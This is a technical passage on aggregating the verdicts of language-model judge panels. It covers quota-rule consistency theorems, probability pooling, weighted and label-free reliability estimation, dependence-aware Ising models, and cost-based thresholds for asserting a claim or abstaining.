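A high enough acceptance threshold also prevents contradictions and still lets the panel judge each claim separately. The threshold depends on *k*, the size of the largest inconsistent set of claims that would become consistent if any one claim were removed. For the climate claims, this set consists of *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*", so *k* is 3. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that the accepted claims are always consistent if each needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the judges.

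Suppose a panel accepted *k* claims that cannot all be true, although any smaller set of them can. Fewer than 1/*k* of the judges rejected any given claim, so the judges who rejected at least one claim cannot make up the whole panel. At least one judge must therefore have accepted all *k* claims, which is impossible if every judge is consistent. The same argument covers contradictions among fewer than *k* claims.

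The required share is more than one half when *k* is 2, more than two thirds when it is 3, and more than 90 percent when it is 10. On a panel of five, four votes are enough to guarantee consistency for *k* up to 4. Larger values of *k* require unanimity.

The proof requires each judge to be consistent across claims. A language model that receives each claim in a separate conversation cannot see its other answers, so it may accept *p*, the conditional and "not *q*". If every model on the panel does this, even a unanimity rule produces a contradiction. To get the guarantee, the editors would have to check each judge's answers for consistency before counting the votes. Judges might answer more consistently if they received connected claims together.

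A supermajority can also leave gaps. Suppose the editors put three connected claims to their five judges:

- *p*: a certain enzyme in the gut breaks the drug down.
- If *p* then *q*: if that enzyme breaks the drug down, grapefruit juice raises the drug's level in the blood.
- *q*: grapefruit juice raises the drug's level in the blood.

| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1, 2 and 3 | True | True | True |
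| Judge 4 | True | False | False |
| Judge 5 | False | True | False |
| Votes for "true" | 4 | 4 | 3 |

By simple majority, the panel would accept all three claims. With a threshold above two thirds, a claim needs four votes, so the panel accepts *p* and the conditional but abstains on *q*, which has only three. The printed entry contains no contradiction, but it omits a claim that follows from the two it states. Readers who combine those two will still conclude that grapefruit juice raises the drug's level, although the panel declined to settle that claim.

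Dietrich and List's 2007 paper gives separate conditions for avoiding contradictions and for avoiding gaps of this kind. Let *n* be the number of judges, and take any set of *s* claims that is inconsistent only as a whole. To avoid a contradiction, the votes required for each claim in the set must add up to more than *n*(*s* − 1). In the grapefruit example, with "not *q*" also requiring four votes, the sum is 12, which is more than 10. For the panel to accept *q* whenever it accepts the two premises, the total votes required for the premises minus the votes required for *q* must be at least *n*(*s* − 2). Here that is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, which is less than 5. If the same threshold applies to all the claims, only unanimity meets both conditions.

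Lowering the requirement for *q* to three votes would fill this gap but create another. The conditional follows from *q*, since it can't be false when *q* is true. But if the same three judges, and no others, accepted both *q* and the conditional, the panel would accept *q* and leave out the conditional.

### Error per claim and error per report

A list of claims can be consistent and still probably contain a mistake. In the preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson described in 1965, an author has good reason to believe every statement in a book but admits in the preface that it surely contains some errors. Each of these beliefs, including the one in the preface, seems reasonable, but they can't all be true.

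Suppose a report makes twenty claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, and the errors are independent. The probability that all twenty are true is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36. The error rate per claim is only 5 percent, but about 64 percent of such reports would contain at least one false claim. The table gives the chance that a report has no errors.

| Certainty of each claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 100 claims |
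|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

For 95 percent of twenty-claim reports to be free of errors, each claim would have to be about 99.7 percent certain.

These figures change if errors are not independent. If all twenty claims rest on one source and are either all true or all false, the whole report is right 95 percent of the time. The other extreme is a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner. Each claim of the form "this ticket will lose" is 95 percent certain, but exactly one of the twenty is false, so the chance that all are true is zero. The philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced the lottery paradox in 1961, and *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2019) describes a version with a million tickets. Someone who believes whatever is 99.9999 percent certain will believe of each ticket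 that it will lose, while knowing that one will win.

Dietrich and List's 2018 paper shows that the supermajority theorem also holds for probabilities, which explains why the threshold fails here. The twenty claims that each ticket will lose and the claim that one ticket will win are inconsistent only when all 21 are taken together. Ruling out the contradiction would require a threshold of at least 20/21, or 95.2 percent, slightly above the 95 percent certainty of each claim that a ticket will lose. Adding more tickets raises both figures, but the certainty always stays slightly below the required threshold.

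Which error rate matters depends on how people use the report. A pharmacist who looks up a single interaction needs the error rate per claim, but a committee that bases a treatment guideline on all twenty claims needs the rate per report. Someone who relies on two claims that are each 95 percent certain can be at least 90 percent sure that both are true, however the errors are related, because the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances of error. Testing a panel's calibration claim by claim won't reveal its error rate per report, because that rate depends on whether mistakes cluster in the same reports. To measure it, the editors would need labelled data for whole reports.

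### From probabilities to accepted claims

Many panels first produce a probability for each claim, for example by averaging the judges' probabilities, and then decide which claims to assert. Dietrich and List (2018) ask whether any rule can make that second step while meeting four conditions. The rule must work for every coherent assignment of probabilities. It must return a consistent set of beliefs that decides every question. It must judge each claim by that claim's probability alone. If every probability is already 0 or 1, it must accept the claims with probability 1 and reject those with probability 0.

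They prove that no rule can meet all four conditions if the list includes every claim that can be built from at least two independent ones with "and", "or" and "not". If every judge is consistent, the share who accept each claim behaves mathematically like a probability, so a rule that converted probabilities into beliefs could also convert vote shares into a panel's verdicts. That voting rule would treat all judges equally, because vote shares don't show who voted for what. But the earlier theorem allows only dictatorships, so no such rule can exist.

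The easiest requirement to give up is that the panel decide every question, since it can abstain. But if the accepted claims must still include everything that follows from them, the only rule left is to accept a claim when its probability is exactly 1. Few claims that a panel of language models considers could justify that much certainty, so the panel would assert almost nothing. Dietrich and List (2019) show that the problem remains even if the same probabilities may permit more than one set of beliefs. They trace the problem to the requirement to judge each claim in isolation, and recommend giving up that requirement.

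The 2018 paper also considers the weaker goal of avoiding only the more obvious contradictions. If every accepted claim has a probability above 80 percent, no group of five or fewer can contradict itself, although a larger group might. This could be enough for readers who combine only a few claims at a time.

One rule that considers claims together comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. It sets the threshold at the probability of a proposition that would remain more likely than not whatever compatible information came to light. In the grapefruit example, if vote shares count as the panel's probabilities, the combination in which all three claims are true has a probability of 60 percent. Ruling out other combinations can only raise that figure, so the threshold is 60 percent and the panel accepts all three claims, including *q*. In the climate example, three combinations have a probability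 of one third each, so only certainties pass the test and the panel accepts none of the three claims. To use this rule, the editors would need to record which claims each judge accepted together, because the totals for each claim are not enough.

In *Aggregating individual credences into collective binary beliefs* (2024), the philosopher Minkyung Wang studies rules that convert several people's probabilities directly into a group's yes-or-no beliefs. In an example from Wang's *Aggregating Credences into a Belief* (2022), the group accepts a claim if the members' average probability for it is at least 0.6.

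| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Person 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Person 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each person's probabilities are coherent, but the group accepts *p* and the conditional, and it also accepts "not *q*", whose average probability is 0.7.

Wang proves that other rules are little better. Suppose a rule works for all coherent probabilities, decides each claim separately, and accepts everything that follows from the claims it accepts. Suppose it also accepts any claim to which every judge assigns probability 1, and doesn't accept any claim to which every judge assigns 0. Then the panel accepts a claim exactly when every member of some fixed group of judges is certain of it. Giving more weight to better judges doesn't avoid this, because the proof doesn't assume that the rule treats judges equally. If the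 rule does treat them equally, the group is the whole panel. If the rule must also decide every question consistently, no such rule exists.

Wang and Kim (2023) show in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* that these results don't require the list to contain every possible combination of claims. For the version with equal treatment, it is enough that a chain of entailments connects each claim to its own denial, where each step may use other claims on the list as extra premises. The list with *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*", "*p* or *q*" and their denials meets this condition. Under such a rule, a panel of five would not accept a claim if four judges assigned it probability 1 and the fifth assigned it 0.99.

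## Rules for combining verdicts, and how they perform when tested

The impossibility results concern lists of connected claims. For a single claim, the editors can choose among many workable rules, which differ mainly in the information they use. Majority voting uses only the verdicts. Other rules also use the judges' past accuracy, the probabilities they give, or the pattern of agreement among them. (Pairwise rankings and wagers are further options, but they assume that a judge has stable preferences.)

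### Weighted votes

Suppose the judges err independently and the editors know each judge's chance *p* of being right. The best rule is then a vote in which each judge has the weight

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The editors add the weights of the judges who vote "true" and subtract the weights of those who vote "false". If the claim was equally likely to be true or false before the vote, a positive total means it is probably true. The rule extends the margin formula to judges of unequal accuracy. Each vote still multiplies or divides the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and taking logarithms turns this into addition and subtraction. When all the judges are equally accurate, the rule is an ordinary majority vote.

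With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 0.41, so it would take six 60 percent judges to outvote one 90 percent judge. Suppose a panel has one 90 percent judge and two 60 percent judges. If the better judge votes "true" and the other two vote "false", the odds that the claim is true are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent. If all three vote "true", the probability is 95 percent. The two weaker judges can never change this panel's verdict, but their votes can determine whether it reaches a 90 percent threshold.

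*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule Optimal Weight and proves that no other rule is more accurate under these assumptions. For questions with *K* possible answers, the weight becomes log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). With four options, a 90 percent judge has a weight of 3.30 and a 60 percent judge has a weight of 1.50, so three 60 percent judges who choose the same option outvote the 90 percent judge. Agreement counts for more than it does with two options because judges who err independently seldom pick the same one of three wrong options. This reasoning fails when all the models tend to choose the same wrong option.

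Ai and colleagues also show that the weighted vote is more accurate than the best judge alone unless that judge's weight equals or exceeds the others' combined weight. Judges who are right 80, 70 and 70 percent of the time reach 82.6 percent together. With judges at 90, 60 and 60 percent, the weighted vote always matches the best judge's verdict, so it is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 79.2 percent for majority voting.

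Lenient judges need a separate weight for each verdict. If a judge accepts 90 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones, its "true" vote has a weight of 0.81 and its "false" vote a weight of 1.79. In either version, the editors need labelled data to find the weights, and a small test can give misleading weights. A judge that gets all twenty claims right in a labelled test would have an estimated accuracy of 100 percent and an infinite weight, so practical systems cap the estimate.

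### Averaging and multiplying probabilities

Judges can also give probabilities, which distinguish a confident "true" from a hesitant one. Suppose three judges put the probability of the grapefruit claim at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Three standard rules for combining these numbers give very different results.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Average of the probabilities | 0.80 |
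| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | Odds of (9 × 9 × 1.5)<sup>1/3</sup>, or 4.95 | 0.83 |
| Independent evidence, even prior | Odds of 9 × 9 × 1.5, or 121.5 | 0.99 |

At a threshold of 90 percent, the editors would print the claim only under the last rule, so they need to know which rule fits their panel.

The linear pool is right if one judge's probability is the correct one to use and the editors have no idea which. It is too cautious when judges have different evidence. If two well-calibrated judges have each read a different study and both assign a probability of 0.9, the two studies together usually justify more than 0.9, but the average is still 0.9.

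The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds. It suits judges who have the same evidence but make random errors in judging its strength, because those errors tend to cancel. If a new study doubles every judge's odds, the pooled odds double too, so it doesn't matter whether the editors pool before or after the judges read the study. The linear pool lacks this property. But one extreme answer can dominate the logarithmic pool. If the judges say 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the linear pool gives 0.60 and the logarithmic pool 0.48.

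Multiplying the odds is right if each judge has separate evidence and started from even odds. If the judges started from a shared prior instead, multiplying their odds counts that prior three times, so two of the three have to be divided out. With a prior of 0.8, or odds of 4, the combined odds are 121.5/4², or 7.6, and the probability is 0.88 instead of 0.99. That is lower than two of the three answers because the third judge's evidence lowered the claim's probability from 0.8 to 0.6.

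Language models learn from much of the same text, so their probabilities are rarely independent evidence. Multiplying their odds would count the same articles about grapefruit juice several times. Either of the two pools is usually a better starting point, although neither can correct an error that all the models share.

### Medians and faulty scores

A judge that grades on a scale can also fail mechanically. If it returns badly formatted text, the software that reads its answer may record a zero. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, study what such faults do to a panel that averages its scores. If a deserved score is 4 and the panel records 4, 4 and 0, the average is 2.67 but the median is still 4. If every judge wrongly returns zero 10 percent of the time, the expected average is 3.6 instead of 4, whatever the size of the panel.

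When judges score several qualities at once, such as accuracy and clarity, Acharya and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. The computation starts from the average, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from that point, takes the weighted average as the new point, and repeats until the point stops moving. Judges far from the rest end up with little weight. The rule withstands any faulty scores from fewer than half the judges, or at most one on a panel of three.

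The geometric median needs no labelled data. To test it, Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open models on three sets of rated answers, formed panels of three, and corrupted up to half of the scores. When the faulty scores jumped at random to the top or bottom of the scale, the geometric median did about 19 percent better than the average. Improvements of a hundredfold or more came from faults far outside the scale, which a simple range check would catch. A panel with 38 billion parameters in total also beat a single model with 675 billion. But in that test they corrupted 30 percent of the scores from both the panel and the single model, and a single model has no other scores to offset a faulty one.

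When no answers were deliberately corrupted, the software failed to read 0.6 percent of them on one data set and 3.4 percent on another. On the second data set, the rate for the smallest model was 33 percent. Recording unreadable answers as missing instead of as zeros would prevent most of the damage under any rule. Averaging remains the better choice for ordinary random errors.

Taking a median or weighting the judges helps little when the judges share a bias. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments from three British universities. They combined the marks by mean, median, a mean weighted by accuracy on 153 labelled assignments, and a rule based on the models' predicted marks. On 608 other assignments, none of these methods reliably improved accuracy,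 and the weighted mean was no better than the best single model at any university. Every model marked weak work too high and strong work too low.

### Estimating reliability without labelled data

Editors who want to weight their judges by reliability may have no labelled claims on a new subject. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating reliability from the judges' answers alone. The algorithm estimates the right answers, giving more weight to judges it rates as reliable, then re-estimates each judge's reliability from how well its answers match those estimates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilise.

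1. Choose a provisional answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's reliability as the share of its verdicts that match the provisional answers.
3. Use those reliabilities as weights to calculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.
4. Re-estimate each judge's reliability as the average probability that its verdicts are right, then return to step 3.

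Suppose judges A, B and C assess 100 claims, about half of them true. They all agree on 60. A is the lone dissenter on 5, B on 10 and C on 25. The table shows the estimates and the resulting probability that A is right when it disagrees with both B and C.

| | A | B | C | A right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with majority | 95.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 41% |
| After one update | 95.2% | 88.8% | 71.9% | 49% |
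| After two updates | 95.6% | 88.3% | 71.4% | 53% |
| Final estimates | 98.3% | 86.2% | 70.7% | 79% |

The algorithm starts with the majority verdict but ends up rejecting it on the five claims where A dissents. It can do this because A agrees with each of the others more often than they agree with each other.

The votes in this example would be equally likely if all three judges were usually wrong, with reliabilities of 1.7, 13.8 and 29.3 percent. With only two possible answers, the editors have to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that three or more options can remove this ambiguity if at least three judges do better or worse than random guessing and if errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

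Independence is the more dangerous assumption. Suppose A is right 80 percent of the time, while B and C are copies of one model that is right 70 percent of the time. B and C always agree, and A agrees with them on 62 percent of claims. The estimates that best fit these votes put the copies' reliability at 100 percent and A's at only 62 percent. Because the copies' agreement counts as evidence of accuracy, A loses its influence even though it is the best judge on the panel.

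Rozza and colleagues tested a simplified version, with one reliability per judge, on nine models of up to 3 billion parameters. The 1,560 questions covered general knowledge, science, common sense and arithmetic. They estimated the reliabilities from the models' answers to half the questions, tested the rule on the other half, and repeated this for ten splits. For comparison, they also calculated the same kind of weights from labelled data. They tested rules that use one answer per model and rules that use eight samples per model, either reduced to the most common answer or kept as the share of samples giving each answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each combination answered correctly.

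| Information from each model | Equal weights | Weights from labelled data | Weights without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Most common of eight samples | 63.1 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Shares of all eight samples | 71.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

The top left figure is for majority voting and the bottom left is for a linear pool. Keeping the shares added 8.4 points, and almost none of that gain came from the extra sampling. Estimated weights added another 5.5 points and did about as well as weights from labelled data.

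Some of this gain arose because a few of the models were weak. The models' individual accuracy ranged from 24 to 75 percent, mostly on questions with four options, so some did little better than guessing. A panel of similarly accurate models would gain much less from weights. The final rule beat the best single model by only 2.0 percentage points, and most of that came from arithmetic, where a model other than the overall best was most accurate. Reliability also depended on the task. One model was right on 74 percent of arithmetic problems but only 38 percent of multiple-choice questions. Estimating the weights separately for each task raised accuracy slightly, to 77.3 percent.

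The method's probabilities are much less useful than its answers. Its average confidence was 99.1 percent, but it was right only 76.9 percent of the time. Such overconfidence is expected when a method treats nine models, and eight samples from each, as independent evidence. An editor who asserted every claim the method rated above 95 percent would assert many false ones. The method also accepts unanimous answers and ignores them when estimating reliability, so it cannot detect a false consensus.

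### Predictions about other judges

The surprisingly popular method, which Drazen Prelec and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to find cases where the majority is wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted.

A standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65 percent of people say yes and predict on average that 90 percent will agree. The other 35 percent know that the capital is Harrisburg, but predict on average that 70 percent will say yes. The average prediction is 83 percent, well above the actual 65 percent, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular. The method works because the people who know the answer also expect the mistake to be common.

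A language model's stated prediction about other models may not reflect any knowledge of them, so Ai and colleagues calculate the predictions from the judges' answers instead. Using answers to many questions, they measure how often judge *i* gives a certain answer when judge *j* gives another. They then combine these frequencies with the judges' actual answers to a question to calculate the predicted number of votes for each answer. This method needs no labelled data and doesn't require a model to have beliefs about the other models.

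When judges are independent and do better than chance, the surprisingly popular rule provably gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. The Inverse Surprising Popularity rule reverses the prediction by calculating the expected votes from the answers the judges did not give.

Suppose two judges are always right and two guess at random on a question with two answers. If both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is two to two. Perfect judges always agree with each other, so the measured frequencies predict 2.33 votes for the right answer and 1.67 for the wrong one. The wrong answer received more votes than predicted, so the surprisingly popular rule chooses it. The inverse rule instead uses the votes the frequencies would predict if every judge had answered the other way. That prediction is 1.67 votes for the right answer, which received two and therefore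 wins. Across all possible votes in this example, the inverse rule is always right, majority voting is right 87.5 percent of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule is right 75 percent of the time.

The inverse rule in effect gives more influence to judges whose answers predict those of other judges. Like the Dawid–Skene method, it can therefore give judges more influence because they make the same mistakes.

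Ai and colleagues also use the same frequencies to estimate each judge's accuracy and set Optimal Weights without labels. In one version, they find the accuracies that best reproduce the agreement between judges. In the other, they treat the inverse rule's answers as correct. The two versions gave identical results for a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The tasks were predicting which of two answers people preferred (UltraFeedback), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU), and predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health program (ARMMAN).

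| Accuracy | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight without labels | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority voting are at most 1.5 points. On MMLU the best model alone did even better, but editors without labelled data wouldn't know which model that was. The models were fairly close in ability, which left less room for weights to help. Ai and colleagues tried 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models, and the improvements over majority voting ranged from 0.5 to 14.2 points. Rozza and colleagues tested a weaker and more uneven panel, on which the inverse rule scored 69.1 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for majority voting.

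Ai and colleagues also looked at the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.2 percent of these. Optimal Weight did better, at 24.8 percent, but was still wrong on about three quarters of them.

### Rules that allow for dependence

A rule can also take account of which judges tend to vote together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, adapt a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighboring particles tend to line up. Let *J<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if judge *j* votes "true" and 0 if it votes "false", and let *y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The probability of a set of votes is proportional to

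exp(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *h<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(*y*)</sup>*J<sub>j</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*<*k*</sub> *W<sub>jk</sub>*<sup>(*y*)</sup>*J<sub>j</sub>J<sub>k</sub>*)

The number *h<sub>j</sub>* sets how readily judge *j* votes "true". The number *W<sub>jk</sub>*, called a coupling, is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to vote "true" together and negative if they tend not to. If every coupling is zero, the judges are independent. If the couplings are the same for true and false claims, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the couplings. If they differ, the best rule also takes pairs of votes into account.

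The conference poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues gives an example with the votes 0, 1, 1. Judges 2 and 3 tend to agree when the claim is false and disagree when it is true. Both voted "true", but their agreement is evidence that the claim is false, and it can outweigh the two-to-one vote.

The paper gives a numerical example with the same three votes, using couplings that don't depend on whether the claim is true. In this example, judges 1 and 3 usually vote together, and judge 2 seldom votes "true" when either of them does.

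| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 votes "false" | 72% | 8.5% |
| Judge 2 votes "true" | 38% | 2.8% |
| Judge 3 votes "true" | 25% | 98% |
| All three, if the judges were independent | 7.0% | 0.23% |
| All three, with the couplings | 0.02% | 0.48% |

If the claim had even odds of being true before the vote, a calculation that assumes the judges are independent puts its probability at 97 percent, even though it uses the correct figures for each judge. Accounting for the couplings lowers the probability to about 4 percent, so the best verdict is 0 (false). This example shows that dependence can reverse a confident verdict, but it does not show that this happens often. The case is extreme, since judge 3 votes "true" on nearly every false claim and these three votes occur together on only about one claim in 400.

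The evidence from real judges is more substantial. Balasubramanian and colleagues used ten models, including three Claude 4.5 models and several from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate. The researchers estimated the couplings from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled examples per task, using an algorithm that, like Dawid and Skene's, alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the parameters.

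| Accuracy | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Same couplings for true and false | Different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better Ising model improved on the weighted vote by about 7 to 10 points without using labels, but the comparison leaves out the best single judge. Fitting these models also takes a lot of data. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so the version with separate couplings has 110 parameters, while the version with shared couplings has 65. The smaller version did slightly better on summaries, the task with the fewest examples.

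Allowing for dependence doesn't always improve accuracy. Rozza and colleagues added a "lure", a wrong answer that attracts several models at once. Their models did share errors more often than independence would predict, but adding the lure slightly lowered accuracy. The two results don't contradict each other, because a lure is a narrower kind of dependence than a full set of couplings, and their models differed far more in ability. Still, editors should test a dependence model on their own kind of claim before relying on it.

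Judges can also respond to features of an answer other than its quality, such as its length. If all the judges favor long answers, their agreement partly measures length, and a rule that models only the judges' accuracy would count that agreement as evidence of quality. *From many voices to one*, by Zhao, Shin and colleagues, proposes a rule that tries to separate quality from such features.

### Combiners trained on labelled data

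With enough labelled data, the editors could train a separate program to learn when to trust each judge. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) describes one called the Consensus Reasoning Engine. It converts each model's answer into numerical features, including its similarity to the other answers, the size of the group it belongs to, the model's stated confidence and past accuracy, and another model's rating of its reasoning. The most successful version links similar answers in a network and estimates the probability that each is correct.

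Kallem used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, with 800 labelled questions from each set for training and validation and 200 for testing. The engine averaged 60.3 percent, compared with 55.6 for the best single model on each set and 52.2 for majority voting. In a simpler version of the engine, removing the features that measure similarity between answers lowered the score by 5.1 points, more than removing any other group of features. The full engine's probabilities were also better calibrated. When it gave an answer 80 to 90 percent confidence, the answer was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the best single model.

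These results need confirmation. The paper reports sampling 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that has only 817. It also says that most of the models repeated a myth on one question while two gave a cautious answer, which is impossible with three models. Kallem acknowledges that the engine may do worse on unfamiliar questions and needs retraining whenever one of the models changes.

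Rozza and colleagues compared their method with trained combiners on the same answers. The best combiner, trained on 780 labelled questions, reached 76.7 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the 76.9 percent that the Dawid–Skene weights achieved without labels. For that panel, labelled data would have been more useful for correcting the 99 percent confidence than for choosing the answers.

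## Setting the threshold between asserting and staying silent

Once the editors have a combined verdict, they have to decide whether it is strong enough to print. Many systems require a minimum number of votes.

### Fixed vote rules

*EdgeJury* applies its vote rule to individual claims. Four small models, two of them copies of Llama 3.1 8B, answer a question and review one another's answers, and a further call merges the results into one answer. A verifier, also a language model, splits that answer into factual claims and compares each with the four original answers. It labels a claim "contradicted" if any answer contradicts it, "consistent" if at least three answers support it and none contradicts it, and "uncertain" otherwise, such as when two answers support it and two don't mention it.

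The system adds a warning to any answer that contains a claim not labeled "consistent". On TruthfulQA, 85.4 percent of answers had no warning, and 88.7 percent of those were right, compared with 76.2 percent of all answers. These figures imply that only about 3 percent of the answers with a warning were right. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions would do far better, so the result needs confirmation.

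About 40 percent of the wrong answers carried no warning. Three supporting answers may come from only two different models, so agreement is weaker evidence here than it would be if each answer came from a different model. *EdgeJury* also reports that the label "consistent" was correct 94.2 percent of the time, but "correct" here means that a person reading the four answers would give the same label, not that the claim was true.

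Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues use two numbers for each question to explain why vote thresholds catch some errors and miss others. Bewilderment, *η*, is the share of runs whose answers are spread across assorted wrong answers. Deceptiveness, *δ*, is the share of the remaining runs that give one tempting wrong answer. The right answer therefore gets a share of (1 − *η*)(1 − *δ*), and the tempting one gets (1 − *η*)*δ*.

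If *η* is 0.6 and *δ* is 0.1, then 36 percent of runs are right, 4 percent give the tempting wrong answer and 60 percent scatter. The right answer wins the vote, but a large panel with a 50 percent threshold would withhold it. If *η* is 0 and *δ* is 0.9, then 90 percent of runs give the tempting wrong answer, which passes the same threshold. As the number of runs grows, the most common answer is almost certain to be right if *δ* is below one half and almost certain to be wrong if it is above.

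Vote thresholds work best when wrong votes are spread across different answers. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had a small Llama 3 model extract three findings from 500 heart surgery reports. As they required more votes, the share of the panel's answers that were correct rose from 94 to 98 percent for the heart's pumping capacity, from 85 to 94 percent for narrowing of the mitral valve, and from 70 to 93 percent for leakage through it. On arithmetic expressions with several operations, the strictest thresholds raised the share only from 48 to 65 percent.

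A model can also be consistently wrong when it acts as a judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports nine runs of GPT-OSS-120B on yes-or-no criteria for coding tasks. On 19.8 percent of the criteria, most runs were wrong. Single runs were right only 10.5 percent of the time on these criteria, so the vote averaged about eight to one for the wrong verdict. The paper adds that a nine-vote majority was never right on these criteria, but that is true by definition, since most runs were wrong on each of them.

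### Thresholds based on costs

These rules give no reason to require three votes instead of four, or 80 percent instead of 95. The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that asserting a false claim costs *L*, staying silent costs *S*, and asserting a true claim costs nothing. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, asserting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. This is less than *S* when

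*p* > 1 − *S*/*L*

If a false entry is 20 times as bad as a missing one, the editors should print a claim only if it is more than 95 percent likely to be true. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 50 percent. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) connects abstention by language models to Chow's rule for optimal abstention. It also cites a 2025 proposal by Kalai and colleagues to give models explicit confidence targets and some credit for admitting that they don't know.

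The formula applies when silence is equally harmful whether the claim is true or false. If silence is harmful only when the claim is true, the threshold is *L*/(*L* + *S*) instead. This raises the threshold only from 95 to 95.2 percent when a false assertion is 20 times as harmful as silence, but from 50 to 67 percent when it is twice as harmful.

The editors can also print the claim with a note that it is disputed. Suppose they assign a penalty of 20 to printing a false claim as fact, 5 to omitting a real interaction, and 1 to adding a note, whether or not the claim is true. They should then print the claim as fact if it is more than 95 percent likely, leave it out if it is less than 20 percent likely, and add the note otherwise.

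A claim and its denial can need different thresholds. A false warning against drinking grapefruit juice with a drug makes some patients give up the juice unnecessarily, while a false statement that the combination is safe could injure them. The editors should therefore require much stronger evidence to call the combination safe than to warn against it.

### Testing a threshold on labelled claims

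Thresholds based on the consequences of asserting or staying silent require a calibrated probability. The editors can estimate it by running the panel on labelled claims of the kind it will judge and counting how often its verdicts at each level of support are right. If 88 percent of its four-to-one verdicts are right, a new four-to-one verdict is about 88 percent likely to be right, which is below a 95 percent threshold, whatever the margin formula gives.

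A good result on a small test may be luck. If 5 percent of the claims a panel asserted were false, the chance that 59 independent ones would all be true is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8 percent. So if a panel makes no errors in 59 such claims, the editors can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 5 percent. If it makes one error, they need 93 claims to reach the same conclusion, and if it makes two, they need 124. To be as confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, they need 299 claims without an error.

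Only claims that the panel asserts count towards these totals. If it abstains on half the claims, the editors need about 118 labelled claims to get 59 assertions. They also have to choose the threshold before the test. If they tried 20 unrelated rules, each with a 5 percent error rate, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would make no errors on 59 claims.

Editors can use another AI model as a judge to reduce the number of claims they must label themselves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), cited in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, its verdicts can at best halve the number of true labels needed to measure that model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 of the model's wrong answers and also rejects 100 right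 ones. Only half of its rejections are then correct, and the editors would still need about 56 percent of the true labels they would need without the judge.

### Conformal prediction

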